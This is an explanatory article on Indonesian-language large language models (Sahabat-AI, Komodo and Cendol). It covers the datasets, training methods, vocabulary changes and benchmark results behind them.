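# Indonesian-language large language models: Sahabat-AI, Komodo, Cendol and the research behind them

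## Indonesia's languages and the datasets built for them

Sahabat-AI, Komodo and Cendol are large language models for Indonesian, the national language, and some of Indonesia's other languages. Such models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, translate and write. The technology group GoTo and the telecoms company Indosat started Sahabat-AI and trained it with AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme. Komodo comes from the company Yellow.ai, and Cendol from academic researchers who had spent several years collecting Indonesian data. The makers of all three took open models from abroad and trained them further on text from Indonesia, so the results depend heavily on what text was available.

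### Many speakers, little text

Indonesia has about 273 million people and more than 700 languages, a tenth of the world's total. Indonesian (Bahasa Indonesia) is a standardised form of Malay, and schools, newspapers and the government use it across the country. The rest are local languages, though some writers call them dialects, and most have dialects of their own. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (Aji, Winata and colleagues, 2022) lists 198 million speakers of Indonesian, 84 million of Javanese, 34 million of Sundanese, 7 million of Madurese, 6 million each of Minangkabau and Buginese, and 3 million of Balinese.

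Very little digital text exists in Indonesia's local languages. In late 2021 Wikipedia had more than 3 GB of articles in Italian and less than 50 MB in Javanese, although the two languages have comparable numbers of speakers. Sundanese had under 25 MB, while European languages with about as many speakers had more than 1.5 GB. Most local languages have no Wikipedia at all. Nearly all news sites publish in Indonesian, and many of the smaller languages are used almost entirely in speech. Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages, lists 440 of Indonesia's languages as endangered.

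Spelling varies in the existing text because few local languages have a standard that everyone follows. Javanese speakers write "what" as *apa* or *opo*, which are pronounced the same, and Sundanese speakers write "red" as *beureum* or *berem*. People also mix languages, often within a single word. For example, *quotenya* ("his quote") adds an Indonesian ending to an English noun, and *ngetag* adds a prefix from Betawi, the language of Jakarta, to the English verb "tag".

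Languages such as Javanese also have registers, levels of politeness with their own vocabulary. A Javanese speaker uses the casual register, Ngoko, with a friend and says *aku* for "me", but uses the formal register, Krama, with an elder and says *kula*. Similarly, "not" is *ora* in the Ngoko of central Java and *mboten* in Krama. (Spelling varies here too, and Aji and colleagues write the Krama pronoun as *kulo*, the way it sounds.) A model trained only on Ngoko would speak too casually to an elder. LoraxBench, a later test, therefore checks registers separately.

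Dialund register also affect which text reaches a model. Aji and colleagues asked native speakers to translate 29 simple sentences into the Ngoko of three regions and into Krama, then ran the results through three programs that guess the language of a text. The best, Google's CLD3, recognised 83% of the central Ngoko sentences as Javanese but only 55% of the eastern ones. Another, fastText, recognised 38% and 10%. These figures are rough because there were only 29 sentences, but the gap is wide. People who build large text collections use such programs to decide what to keep, so they would lose eastern Javanese text without intending to.

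### Tokens, training and weights

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train it on raw text to continue any passage one token at a time, which produces a base model. This stage costs the most, so groups with modest budgets usually take someone else's base model and continue training it on new text, in this case in Indonesian and local languages. This is called continued pre-training. The resulting model still only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on pairs of requests and good answers so that it does what the user asks.

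All of this depends on the original developer publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, but its licence may limit what they do with it, and its training data may stay private. AI Singapore publishes SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages, and SEA-HELM, a set of tests for those languages formerly called BHASA. Much of the public argument for such models concerns language sovereignty, the aim that a country should control the data, models and computers through which AI handles its languages.

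Continued pre-training needs large amounts of raw text, while instruction tuning and testing need smaller amounts of material that people have labelled, translated or checked. In 2020, Indonesian had plenty of raw text, though it was badly scattered, and the local languages had hardly any data of either kind.

### From IndoNLU to SEACrowd

Many earlier researchers working on Indonesian had published neither their data nor their code, so nobody could repeat their results. In *IndoNLU*, Wilie, Vincentio and colleagues (2020) gathered twelve tasks from that earlier work, such as judging whether a review is favourable or finding the names of people in a news story. For each task, they fixed which examples to use for training and which for testing. They also assembled Indo4B, a corpus of about four billion Indonesian words (23 GB) from web crawls, film subtitles, news, Wikipedia and Twitter. They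 released all of it except the tweets, which Twitter's rules barred them from sharing.

They trained IndoBERT on this corpus. It learns by guessing blanked-out words and is good for sorting and labelling text rather than writing it. The IndoBERT models beat the multilingual ones on eight of the twelve tasks, but the average scores were close. On classifying texts, the largest IndoBERT scored 88.4 and XLM-R, a foreign model trained on about a hundred languages, scored 88.3. XLM-R was slightly ahead on labelling the words within a text. But IndoBERT was 40% smaller, and it did worse mainly on texts full of English names.

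IndoBERT could not generate text and had not learned any local languages. In *IndoNLG*, Cahyawijaya, Winata and colleagues (2021) addressed both problems. They added Javanese and Sundanese text from Wikipedia and a web crawl to Indo4B to create Indo4B-Plus. It contained 26.6 million words of Javanese, about one word for every three speakers, compared with some 18 words per speaker of Indonesian. They used it to train two small text-generating models, IndoBART and IndoGPT, which they tested on summarization, question answering, chat and translation. They built the Javanese and Sundanese translation tests from aligned Bible verses. The corpus, models and tests are all public.

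To keep Indonesian from dominating training, the team changed how often it sampled each language. A language with share $p_i$ of the corpus gets a new share of $p_i^{0.7}/\sum_j p_j^{0.7}$. An exponent below 1 favours small shares, and by the team's count the combined share of the two local languages rose from about 1% to about 3%. This only repeats the same sentences more often, so the team also went back to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for new text and trained a second IndoBART on the larger corpus. The table shows the larger corpus's effect on translation in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

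| | Sundanese | Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the corpus | 18.4 → 82.6 million | 26.6 → 331 million |
| Share of the corpus | 0.51% → 2.07% | 0.73% → 8.29% |
| Translation from Indonesian | 12.40 → 12.68 | 26.06 → 33.14 |
| Translation into Indonesian | 16.11 → 15.89 | 34.20 → 34.53 |

Training on four times as much Sundanese text barely changed the BLEU scores for translation, which rose 0.28 in one direction and fell 0.22 in the other. Differences that small could easily be chance. Twelve times as much Javanese text raised the score by seven points for translation into Javanese but barely changed it for translation from Javanese. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that the amount of text matters more for writing a small language than for reading it. The Javanese results fit that conclusion, but the Sundanese results fit only if a fourfold increase was too small to show the effect.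 The scores are also not fully reliable. For Sundanese, the original IndoBART had a higher BLEU score than mBART, a foreign model nearly five times its size, but human judges preferred mBART's translations.

By the time the survey *One Country, 700+ Languages* appeared, the same researchers were contributing to nearly all of this work. Samuel Cahyawijaya and Genta Indra Winata co-wrote all the main works from IndoNLU to SEACrowd, and Cahyawijaya is also the first author of Cendol. Alham Fikri Aji, Fajri Koto, Rahmad Mahendra, Holy Lovenia and Ayu Purwarianti appear almost as often. The regular institutions are Institut Teknologi Bandung, Universitas Indonesia and the company Prosa.ai in Indonesia, along with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi. The ride-hailing company Gojek, now part of GoTo, contributed three authors each to IndoNLU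 and IndoNLG, years before Sahabat-AI.

Much of this work happens outside Indonesia. Three of IndoNLU's eleven authors list a foreign university, and nine of the 2022 survey's twelve list an institution abroad, though those nine include foreign colleagues such as Sebastian Ruder of Google Research. A shortage of equipment is probably part of the reason. Aji and colleagues estimate that the whole computer science faculty of the country's top university had fewer than ten GPUs, the chips used to train models.

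The survey recommended that researchers collect parallel text, the same sentences in Indonesian and in each local language, because so many Indonesians speak both. Two months later, *NusaX* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022) provided a first set. Native speakers translated 1,000 Indonesian comments and reviews into ten local languages, from Acehnese to Toba Batak, and the dataset also includes an English version. Each language had at least two translators, who corrected each other's work. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, the team secretly deleted words from 5% of the sentences. In a sample of 100 corrected Sundanese translations, checkers had replaced Indonesian words with Sundanese ones in 55, compared with 10 for Javanese. Winata and colleagues suspect that Sundanese speakers switch into Indonesian so regularly that they have adopted many Indonesian words even where Sundanese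 has its own.

Finding translators was the hard part, because the usual online marketplaces for such work do not cover these languages. The team recruited through campus forums and language clubs, and found the two translators it needed per language for only ten languages. One translator printed out the spreadsheet, filled it in by hand and sent back a photograph. Tests on the finished dataset showed that existing models carried over poorly to the more distant languages. Logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, scored 77 at classifying Buginese reviews as positive, negative or neutral, while the large version of XLM-R scored 70.

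A good deal of data already existed, but it was on private drives and forgotten web pages. In July 2022, *NusaCrowd* (2022) invited volunteers to help bring it together, with a points system to credit each person's contribution. Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2022) describe the four-step procedure in their report on the finished collection, also titled *NusaCrowd*. First, a volunteer filled in an online form about a dataset. An expert then checked the description, including whether the language was correct and how the labels had been produced, and added it to a public catalogue. Next, someone wrote a loader, a short program that fetches the data from its owner and converts it to one of 13 common formats. Finally, two maintainers had to approve the loader before it went online.

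NusaCrowd collected 137 datasets, 118 of them with loaders, in 19 languages. Fourteen of the datasets had previously been private. NusaCrowd holds no copies, so the owners keep control. People had made or checked about 90% of the datasets. Language coverage is thin because about three quarters of the collection is Indonesian text, and two of the 19 languages belong to neighbouring countries. Still, researchers could now load dozens of datasets in one format, and the Cendol team later built its instruction data on NusaCrowd.

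*SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to all of Southeast Asia. Its first author, Holy Lovenia, works at AI Singapore. The paper reports 498 catalogued datasets, 399 of them with loaders, for 980 of the region's roughly 1,300 languages. But more than 700 of those 980 languages have only one or two datasets, often just a word list, and only 23 have twenty or more. The team also sorted 259 pieces of its test data by origin. About 70% had no particular connection to local culture, many of them machine translations from English, and only a tenth came from people who had set out to capture that culture.

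Translated data matter because translations are recognisably stiff and close to the source language, a style linguists call translationese. Lovenia and colleagues trained a program to tell it from natural writing and applied it to the answers of 18 models. The program classed 42% of the Indonesian answers as natural, and 12% of the Filipino ones. Across languages, SEA-LION did best with 59%, while GPT-4 managed 17% and AYA-101 only 8%, although AYA-101 had come first on the tests of understanding. The program is right only 79% of the time and the models date from 2024 or before, so the percentages deserve little weight by themselves, but the ranking suggests that a model can understand these languages well and still write them in translationese.

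### Writing, translating or generating the missing text

Most local languages have no undiscovered archive of text, so someone has to produce new text. *NusaWrites* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023) is the first careful comparison of ways to do this. Native speakers translated Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews into eleven local languages, producing 72,444 sentences in all. Native speakers also wrote 57,409 paragraphs in ten languages, each at least 100 words long, on set topics such as food, sport or religion, using only the local language except for names. The study then compared these texts with Wikipedia, the usual source of text collected from the web, for five languages.

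The clearest difference was in English loan words, which made up about 0.1% of the written paragraphs, about 1% of the translations, and 5% to 15% of Wikipedia in Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese. Subject matter explains some of this, since an encyclopedia article on chemistry will contain more foreign words than a paragraph about food, even if the same person writes both. Variety of vocabulary, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues also count in favour of native writing, hardly differed between the three sources for Javanese and Sundanese, and was slightly greater in Wikipedia for Minangkabau. It differed greatly between sources for Buginese, whose Wikipedia consists mostly of short articles based on one template. Small models trained on the translations or the paragraphs also predicted the NusaX sentences better than models trained on Wikipedia. However, NusaX consists of translated reviews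 and comments, similar to the texts the translators in this project had worked on.

Native writing is slow and depends on finding writers. The team found only one suitable Buginese translator and had to leave that language out of the translations. By 2025, text written by other models was a possible cheaper alternative. Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025) tried it on short stories in Javanese and Sundanese in *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*. Each story has four sentences, followed by a sensible ending and a wrong one. They had six models each write 1,000 stories per language on subjects such as weddings, farming and food. For comparison, they ran 1,000 Indonesian stories through Google Translate, and four native speakers wrote over 1,100 stories by hand for testing.

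Native speakers read 50 stories from each source. They judged the endings correct in 80% to 96% of the stories by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, but in none of those by the open-weight model Mixtral. They found 96% of GPT-4o's Sundanese stories culturally relevant, the same share as for stories written by people. Only 14% of translated stories were judged relevant, even after native speakers had corrected them and swapped in local names and foods.

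When the team trained a model to pick the right ending, stories by GPT-4o and Claude gave about 72% accuracy and machine-translated stories gave 69%. Part of that lead may come from the test, whose handwritten stories followed the same list of topics as the model-written ones. In a second experiment, the team trained Sahabat-AI to write the final sentence itself. The version trained on machine translation beat the one trained on Claude's stories on five of six automatic scores. In Javanese, it scored 21.8 against 20.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an ending shares with a human-written one. But human judges who saw the two endings side by side slightly preferred the Claude-trained version in both languages.

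The judges' view probably deserves more weight than the automatic scores, because a story can end well in words that the reference ending does not contain. The automatic scores also favour translation less firmly than Pranida and colleagues write. They state that it beat all model-written data in Javanese, but in their results the version trained on stories by Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 23.2, higher than either. They did not ask the judges to assess that version.

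## Training Komodo, Cendol and Sahabat-AI

None of the three teams could realistically have trained a model from nothing. Base models now learn from trillions of tokens, while the Sahabat-AI team had about 29 billion distinct tokens of Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese for its first 9B model (one with roughly 9 billion weights). An existing base model already has general knowledge and some ability to reason and write code, so a team that adapts one only has to teach it the new languages. This is easier because Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English, but harder because foreign developers include little Indonesian in their training data. Indonesian made up 0.03% of the training text of Llama 2, the Meta model behind Komodo and part of Cendol, according to *Cendol* (Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024).

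For Komodo, Yellow.ai added words to the model's vocabulary and trained it on more raw text. The Cendol team went straight to instruction tuning on a very large scale. For Sahabat-AI, GoTo and AI Singapore relied mainly on raw text.

### Adding words to the vocabulary

Yellow.ai released Komodo-7B in March 2024. *Komodo* (Owen, Tripathi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team first changed Llama 2's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and write. Its 32,000 tokens suited English, where a word took 1.67 tokens on average. An Indonesian word took 2.86, because many common words were missing from the list and had to be split into fragments. The team added about 2,000 frequent Indonesian words and 1,000 words from local languages, each as a single token. This lowered the average from 2.86 to 2.03 tokens for an Indonesian word and from 2.66 to 2.00 for a word in a local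 language.

A passage of 100 Indonesian words therefore shrank from about 286 tokens to 203. A model does a full round of computation for every token it writes, so using fewer tokens makes it faster and cheaper to run. It can also take in more text at once.

Developers usually extend a vocabulary by building a second one from text in the new language and merging the two, as others had done for Chinese and Hindi. Owen and colleagues tried this too, but adding whole words worked better for Indonesian. Adding more than 3,000 words brought little further gain and slowed training. A model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The new words had none, so the team gave each of them the average of all the existing embeddings, and their embeddings then diverged during training.

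The new training text included Indonesian schoolbooks for grades 1 to 12, film subtitles, news and informal conversations. Some passages switched language with every sentence, so the model had to use, for example, an Indonesian sentence to predict the next one in English. The team did this with every combination of English, Indonesian and 11 local languages: Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Dayak Ngaju, Javanese, Lampungese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Sundanese and Batak Toba. They report 8.79 billion tokens and three passes over the data. In its post *Komodo-7B*, Yellow.ai equates 8.5 billion tokens with more than 20 GB, about the size of the Indo4B corpus.

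To save money and memory, Owen and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ (size $d \times r$) and $A$ (size $r \times k$), and the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 5,000 by 5,000 and $r$ is 128, training adjusts 1.28 million numbers instead of 25 million. Leaving $W$ unchanged also protects what the model learned in its original training. Komodo roughly matched Llama 2 on English tests except in mathematics, which hardly appeared in the new training text.

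Continued pre-training took about 300 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, and instruction tuning took another 36 hours, for a total of about 2,700 chip-hours. The instruction data came from public datasets, ChatGPT's answers, and exercises such as multiple-choice questions based on the standard Indonesian dictionary.

Owen and colleagues compared the finished Komodo model with twelve others on nine tests. Komodo averaged 71.1, behind GPT-4 at 74.7 but ahead of the best version of GPT-3.5 at 68.9. An early SEA-LION model averaged 38.9. Komodo's lead over GPT-3.5 depends on a single test, in which the model judges how an Indonesian sentence relates to an English one. Yellow.ai made that test from the same schoolbooks it used for training, though it kept the test items out of the training data. Komodo scored 90.5 on it and GPT-3.5 scored 66.8. Without that test, GPT-3.5 would average 69.2 and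 Komodo 68.7. GPT-3.5 also scored higher on IndoMMLU, a collection of Indonesian school exam questions, with 52.7 to Komodo's 43.2.

Komodo's best result was on the NusaX reviews, where it scored 79.3 against 74.6 for the next model, Aya-101. It came first in Acehnese, Buginese, Dayak Ngaju, Madurese and Batak Toba. It could also translate directly between local languages, of which Google Translate then covered only Javanese and Sundanese.

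The team also tuned the original Llama 2 on Komodo's instructions, without the added words or the extra raw text. This model scored 68.9 and Komodo 72.6, on a slightly different average from the one in the main comparison. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 had scored 32.9 in that comparison, so most of the improvement seems to come from the instructions. Some of it is because the instructions covered several of the tested tasks. Google's Gemma 7B, tuned in the same way, reached 70.1, so a better base model provided part of the gain that Llama 2 got from 300 hours of training.

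### Fifty million instructions

The Cendol researchers had far more instructions, a collection of 53.5 million that they described in April 2024. About 41 million came from NusaCrowd. For each type of task, the researchers wrote 10 to 20 ways of phrasing the request and combined these with NusaCrowd's labelled examples. A review labelled "positive", for instance, became a request to judge the review, followed by the answer "positive". Another 6.2 million instructions drew on general knowledge, mostly from the Indonesian Wikipedia and WikiHow. A further 6.3 million were requests for text in 18 local languages, based on local-language Wikipedias and paragraphs that native speakers had written for NusaWrites. The remaining 8,200 or so were mostly poems but included 187 handwritten examples on safety.

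The team used this collection to tune seven models with 300 million to 13 billion weights. Five started from mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and two from Llama 2. The team first trained each model on 18 million task instructions to produce a "Cendol-Instruct" version, then on 12.8 million instructions of the other kinds to produce "Cendol-Chat". The training took 40 days on servers with four or eight A100 chips, or at least 3,840 chip-hours.

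The best Instruct model, an mT5 with 3.7 billion parameters, beat existing models of similar size by about 20 points on language understanding. But the benchmark included tasks from its training, and the Cendol models scored 20 to 30 points lower on unfamiliar tasks. The team attributes about 10 points of that drop to the unfamiliar tasks being harder. The Instruct models also failed almost every general request, such as a question about Indonesia. The Chat models handled these requests better, but they lost up to 10 points on the original tasks, and human judges gave few of their answers the top grade.

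Larger Cendol models were better at understanding local languages they had not been trained on, but no better at translating into them. As with IndoBART, writing in a language seems to require more training text in that language.

Cendol's most useful finding for other developers is about LoRA. The team trained all the weights of the smaller models but used LoRA, with a rank of $r = 128$, for the two 13-billion-parameter models. The table compares three of the mT5 models.

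| Weights | Training | Understanding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | full | 52.1 | 35.2 |
| 3.7 billion | full | 59.8 | 42.8 |
| 13 billion | LoRA | 47.5 | 32.1 |

The largest model came last, even behind one with less than a tenth of its weights. The Llama 2 models showed the same pattern in understanding, where the fully trained 7B scored 56.8 and the 13B trained with LoRA scored 48.2. The team never trained one model both ways, so the results do not show exactly how much LoRA lowered the scores, and different settings might have reduced the loss. Still, it is hard to explain without LoRA why a 13B model scored below a 1.2B one. Komodo improved with LoRA, but Owen and colleagues did not try full training, which might have improved it more.

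*Cendol* also tested a vocabulary built from Indonesian text to save computation. It cut the number of tokens by 21% for Indonesian and 15% for local languages, and the model generated text about 19% faster. Scores rose by three points for understanding and fell by half a point for writing. These results support Yellow.ai's decision to change the vocabulary, although Yellow.ai extended the existing one instead of replacing it.

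Cendol's models did badly on local knowledge, scoring between 13% and 24% on IndoMMLU, the worst group in the comparison. Llama 2 13B scored 35% and the Cendol model made from it only 22%, so tuning may have damaged what the original could do. The team claims the best results on figures of speech in Javanese (55.8%) and Sundanese (55.5%). But that test offers two choices, so guessing would give about 50%, and the best rival was less than a point behind in each language.

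The team also concluded that safety training in English carries over to Indonesian. They machine-translated three English test sets, two of which measure how often a model gives a harmless sentence a higher probability than a hateful one. On one of these two, the Cendol models made from Llama 2 scored 25% and 29%, while those made from mT5 scored between 2% and 7%. Meta had built safety measures into Llama 2, but Google had not built them into mT5.

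This evidence is weak, partly because the two base models also differ in design and training text. Meta's chat versions of Llama 2, which had extra safety tuning, scored lower than Cendol, at 20% and 21%. On the third test, which checks whether answers are true, the order was reversed. Cendol's Llama 2 7B version got 31% right, and four of its five mT5 versions got 88% or more. The researchers warn that machine translations of English tests miss much of what is sensitive in Indonesia.

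*IndoSafety* (2025), a safety test in Indonesian languages, leaves out Cendol and Komodo because they responded too poorly to its prompts. Cendol has remained more useful as a starting point for small specialised models. *Lius* (2026), for example, adapts three of Cendol's mT5 versions, the largest with 1.2 billion weights, to translate Kupang Malay, and mixes in 1,000 of Cendol's original training examples to preserve the models' earlier skills.

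### From Gemma to SEA-LION to Sahabat-AI

GoTo and Indosat launched Sahabat-AI in November 2024 with models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. The 9B model is based on Google's Gemma 2. AI Singapore continued Gemma 2's pre-training on Southeast Asian text to make SEA-LION v3, then worked with GoTo to turn SEA-LION into Sahabat-AI.

AI Singapore's round was by far the larger. The model card for *Gemma2 9B CPT SEA-LIONv3*, its page of technical details, lists about 200 billion tokens of text. Training took 10 days on 64 H100 chips, Nvidia's successor to the A100, for a total of 15,360 chip-hours. English and code made up about 45% of the text, Indonesian 13%, and nine other languages the rest. AI Singapore names Javanese and Sundanese among the languages SEA-LION supports, but lists no source specifically in either.

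The second round added them. GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1* gives the full mix, in billions of tokens:

| | Distinct text | Times used | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 28.0 | 1 | 28.0 | 55% |
| English and code | 19.7 | 1 | 19.7 | 39% |
| Javanese | 0.92 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 3% |
| Sundanese | 0.39 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 3% |

The developers had only 0.39 billion tokens of Sundanese text, so they used it 3.8 times to reach about 1.5 billion. Without repetition, Sundanese would have made up 0.8% of the mix and Javanese 1.9%. The resampling for IndoBART had worked the same way. The developers probably included English and code to keep the model from losing its existing skills, a standard precaution in continued pre-training.

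This round ran for 7 days on 32 H100 chips, a total of 5,376 chip-hours, or about a third of what AI Singapore had used for SEA-LION v3. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the bill would be around $16,000, not counting staff, data preparation or failed attempts. The project paid none of the much larger cost of making Gemma 2, which Google had covered.

The benefit of the extra Indonesian text is less clear. Most of that text came from the SEA-LION Pile, AI Singapore's text collection, which had also supplied most of the Indonesian for SEA-LION v3, so the two selections may overlap heavily. In GoTo's own tests, the second round improved Javanese and Sundanese but not Indonesian. This fits AI Singapore's later finding, described in Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, that for the next SEA-LION, Indonesian text new to the model helped more than text it had probably already been trained on.

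Unlike Yellow.ai, the developers kept the vocabulary of their base model. AI Singapore did the same for its next version after checking that Google's vocabulary handled Southeast Asian languages well. A team can add missing words with fairly little computing, as Yellow.ai did, but replacing the whole vocabulary usually means repeating all of the pre-training.

For instruction tuning, the developers used 771,000 pairs of requests and answers: 448,000 in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese, 98,000 in Sundanese and 129,000 in English. Javanese and Sundanese made up a quarter of the instructions, compared with 6% of the raw text. Many of the pairs were synthetic, and the team picked others from public datasets with help from native speakers. The developers do not name the model used to generate the synthetic pairs in the model card, which also appears as NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*.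 Pranida and colleagues later found large differences in how well various models generate Javanese and Sundanese, so the choice of model could affect the quality of the pairs.

In this stage, the developers first trained all the weights on the pairs, without LoRA, which took about 4 hours on eight H100 chips. For the next 2 hours they used "on-policy alignment", in which the model writes its own answers and training pushes it towards the better ones. They do not explain who or what judged the answers. Finally, they merged the best checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) into one model. Merging combines the copies' weights, often by averaging them. Tuning and alignment together took 48 chip-hours, less than 1% of the time used for the second round of pre-training.

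GoTo warns that its first models "have not been aligned for safety" and leaves that work to developers and users. The warning also applies to the 8B model.

### The 8B, 70B and 27B models

The 8B model was released alongside the 9B one but is based on Meta's Llama 3, according to GoTo's *Sahabat-AI* collection. The launch statement quoted in The Star's *Indonesia's Indosat, GoTo launch local-language AI model* (2024) says the Indian company Tech Mahindra and AI Singapore trained Sahabat-AI using Nvidia's NeMo software. But GoTo lists a different program, MosaicML Composer, for the 9B base model.

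A model with 70 billion weights followed in June 2025, as Fortune reported in *Indonesia’s Indosat and Goto unveil a new ‘sovereign AI’ that can chat* (2025). It uses Llama 3.1 and adds Balinese and Batak Toba to Javanese and Sundanese. It can take in 128,000 tokens at once, compared with 8,192 for the 9B model. At two bytes per weight, it needs about 140 GB of memory, or two H100 chips, compared with about 20 GB for the 9B model.

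GoTo's *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT* credits contributors from five Indonesian universities. Two of them, Udayana University in Bali and the University of North Sumatra, are in the home regions of the new languages. Some contributors were student interns. One of them, Komang Ayu of Udayana, told IT Brief Asia about learning to collect and prepare datasets for the model.

GoTo published much less about how it trained the 70B model. The model card has no table of training text and does not give the number of instructions, chips or hours used in training. Readers therefore cannot tell how much Balinese or Batak Toba text the model was trained on, or how often its developers repeated that text. The card also does not mention SEA-LION as a foundation, although GoTo says elsewhere that its models from 8B to 70B are built on it. GoTo says it aligned the model for "general safety topics" but does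 not list the topics or the languages, and it still advises developers to do their own safety tuning.

GoTo's newest model has 27 billion parameters. The company presented it at Bali Tech Week in October 2026 (Prayoga, 2026, *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini*). According to a sponsored article in The Jakarta Post, *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026), GoTo trained the model for Indonesian and four regional languages. These are probably the same four as in the 70B model. It is unclear what licence the model has, whether GoTo aligned it for safety, and whether it carries the Sahabat-AI name. By May 2026 GoTo was already calling its earlier models "GoTo-AI".

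The base model is also uncertain, but SEA-LION v4 is a plausible candidate. AI Singapore released it in late 2025 and built it on Google's Gemma 3, which also has 27 billion weights. GoTo had used SEA-LION before, though a matching size is only weak evidence that it did so again.

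## How well the models handle Indonesian languages and culture

Training on local text helped Sahabat-AI in some languages and not in others. The most direct evidence comes from the developers' own tests, which compared the 9B base model with the two models it came from, Gemma 2 and SEA-LION v3. They used SEA-HELM, whose tasks include answering questions, judging sentiment, spotting toxic comments, summarising, and translating to and from English. GoTo adjusted the scores so that random guessing earns about zero. The English scores come from a separate set of harder tests in subjects such as mathematics and science.

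| | Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 9B | Sahabat-AI 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 58.6 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| Javanese | 63.8 | 63.4 | 69.9 |
| Sundanese | 54.6 | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| English | 13.3 | 22.0 | 19.6 |

The final round of training raised scores by 6.5 points in Javanese and 5.5 in Sundanese but lowered them by 2.4 in Indonesian, which made up more than half of the training text. This is most likely because SEA-LION v3 had already been trained on plenty of Indonesian but probably little Javanese or Sundanese. A model seems to gain much more from its first good supply of text in a language than from later additions. The losses in Indonesian and English look like mild forgetting, where new training overwrites older skills, but they are small and some of the datasets had only 100 items, so chance may account for part of them.

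Scores in different languages are not comparable because each language has a different test. The developers added Javanese and Sundanese to SEA-HELM themselves, and only for the tasks where they could. Gemma 2 is surely not better at Javanese than at Indonesian, even though its Javanese score in the table is higher.

The choice of base model mattered about as much as the local training. The 8B Sahabat-AI base model averaged 59.4 across the three Indonesian languages, ten points above the Llama 3 model of the same size, but Gemma 2 scored 59.0 without any local training.

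### School exams

The instruction-tuned 9B model shows a similar pattern when compared with Google's tuned version of Gemma 2. According to GoTo's *gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct*, it scored 8.0 points higher in Javanese and 5.7 higher in Sundanese, but only 0.8 higher in Indonesian. It also scored 7.2 points higher in English, so instruction tuning may have made up for the earlier loss. The comparison includes an older SEA-LION but not the tuned SEA-LION v3, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GoTo's own work.

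GoTo also used IndoMMLU, the collection of Indonesian school exam questions on which Komodo and Cendol had done poorly. It covers science, social science, the humanities, Indonesian, and local languages and cultures at primary, middle and high school level. Fajri Koto and colleagues published it in 2023 in *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia*. Sahabat-AI got 62.6% right and Gemma 2 got 61.4%. GoTo says it tested on samples of 100 to 1,000 items per dataset, and even with 1,000 questions, chance can move these scores by about three points in either direction. The 1.2-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that Sahabat-AI is better than Gemma 2 at Indonesian school subjects.

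### Twenty languages and two registers

Aji and Cohn (2025) ran the broadest outside test, *LORAXBENCH*. They started from Indonesian datasets instead of English ones to keep the content relevant. They removed questions that depended on knowing Jakarta and replaced absurd wrong answers, such as taking a rocket to the local market. Native speakers then translated the items into 19 local languages, and other native speakers checked the translations. The Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese translations come in both casual and formal versions. The full test has about 85,000 items.

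The table shows scores in casual Javanese. The translation score measures overlap with a human translation, and the other figures are percentages of correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash is one of Google's commercial models.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 9B | Sahabat-AI 9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a likely cause or effect | 72.3 | 72.9 | 79.7 | 91.8 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 64.5 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 83.1 |
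| Answering questions about a passage | 69.1 | 62.5 | 76.5 | 74.1 |
| Answering the same questions without the passage | 8.1 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 16.5 |
| Translating into Indonesian | 77.6 | 78.3 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| Answering questions about culture | 59.4 | 65.9 | 72.4 | 77.3 |

Sahabat-AI beat Gemma 2 on all six tasks, which supports the developers' claim of a real improvement in Javanese. Its 13-point lead on culture is the most interesting result, since it had almost no lead on IndoMMLU. Its larger lead on questions without a passage is harder to interpret because Aji and Cohn counted a reply as correct if it contained the expected wording, so a model's phrasing affects its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on these questions than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 26.8. However, Aji and Cohn found a similar overall trend when a Gemini model graded the answers instead.

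Sahabat-AI also outperformed Gemma 2 in casual Madurese, although GoTo does not list Madurese among the model's languages. Averaged over the six tasks, its lead was 7.8 points in casual Madurese, compared with 9.0 in casual Javanese and 8.0 in casual Sundanese. Some of what the model learned from Javanese may carry over to Madurese, a neighbouring language. Instruction tuning may also have made the model better at this kind of task in any language.

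Aji and Cohn find that Sahabat-AI does slightly better than the other open models, but that regional models as a group have no clear lead. Cendol scored 50% on cause and effect in casual Javanese, no better than guessing. Sailor2 8B, a model for Southeast Asia, scored 35% on culture, where guessing would give 33%. Gemma 3 12B, a newer and slightly larger general model, came within a point of Sahabat-AI on three of the six tasks.

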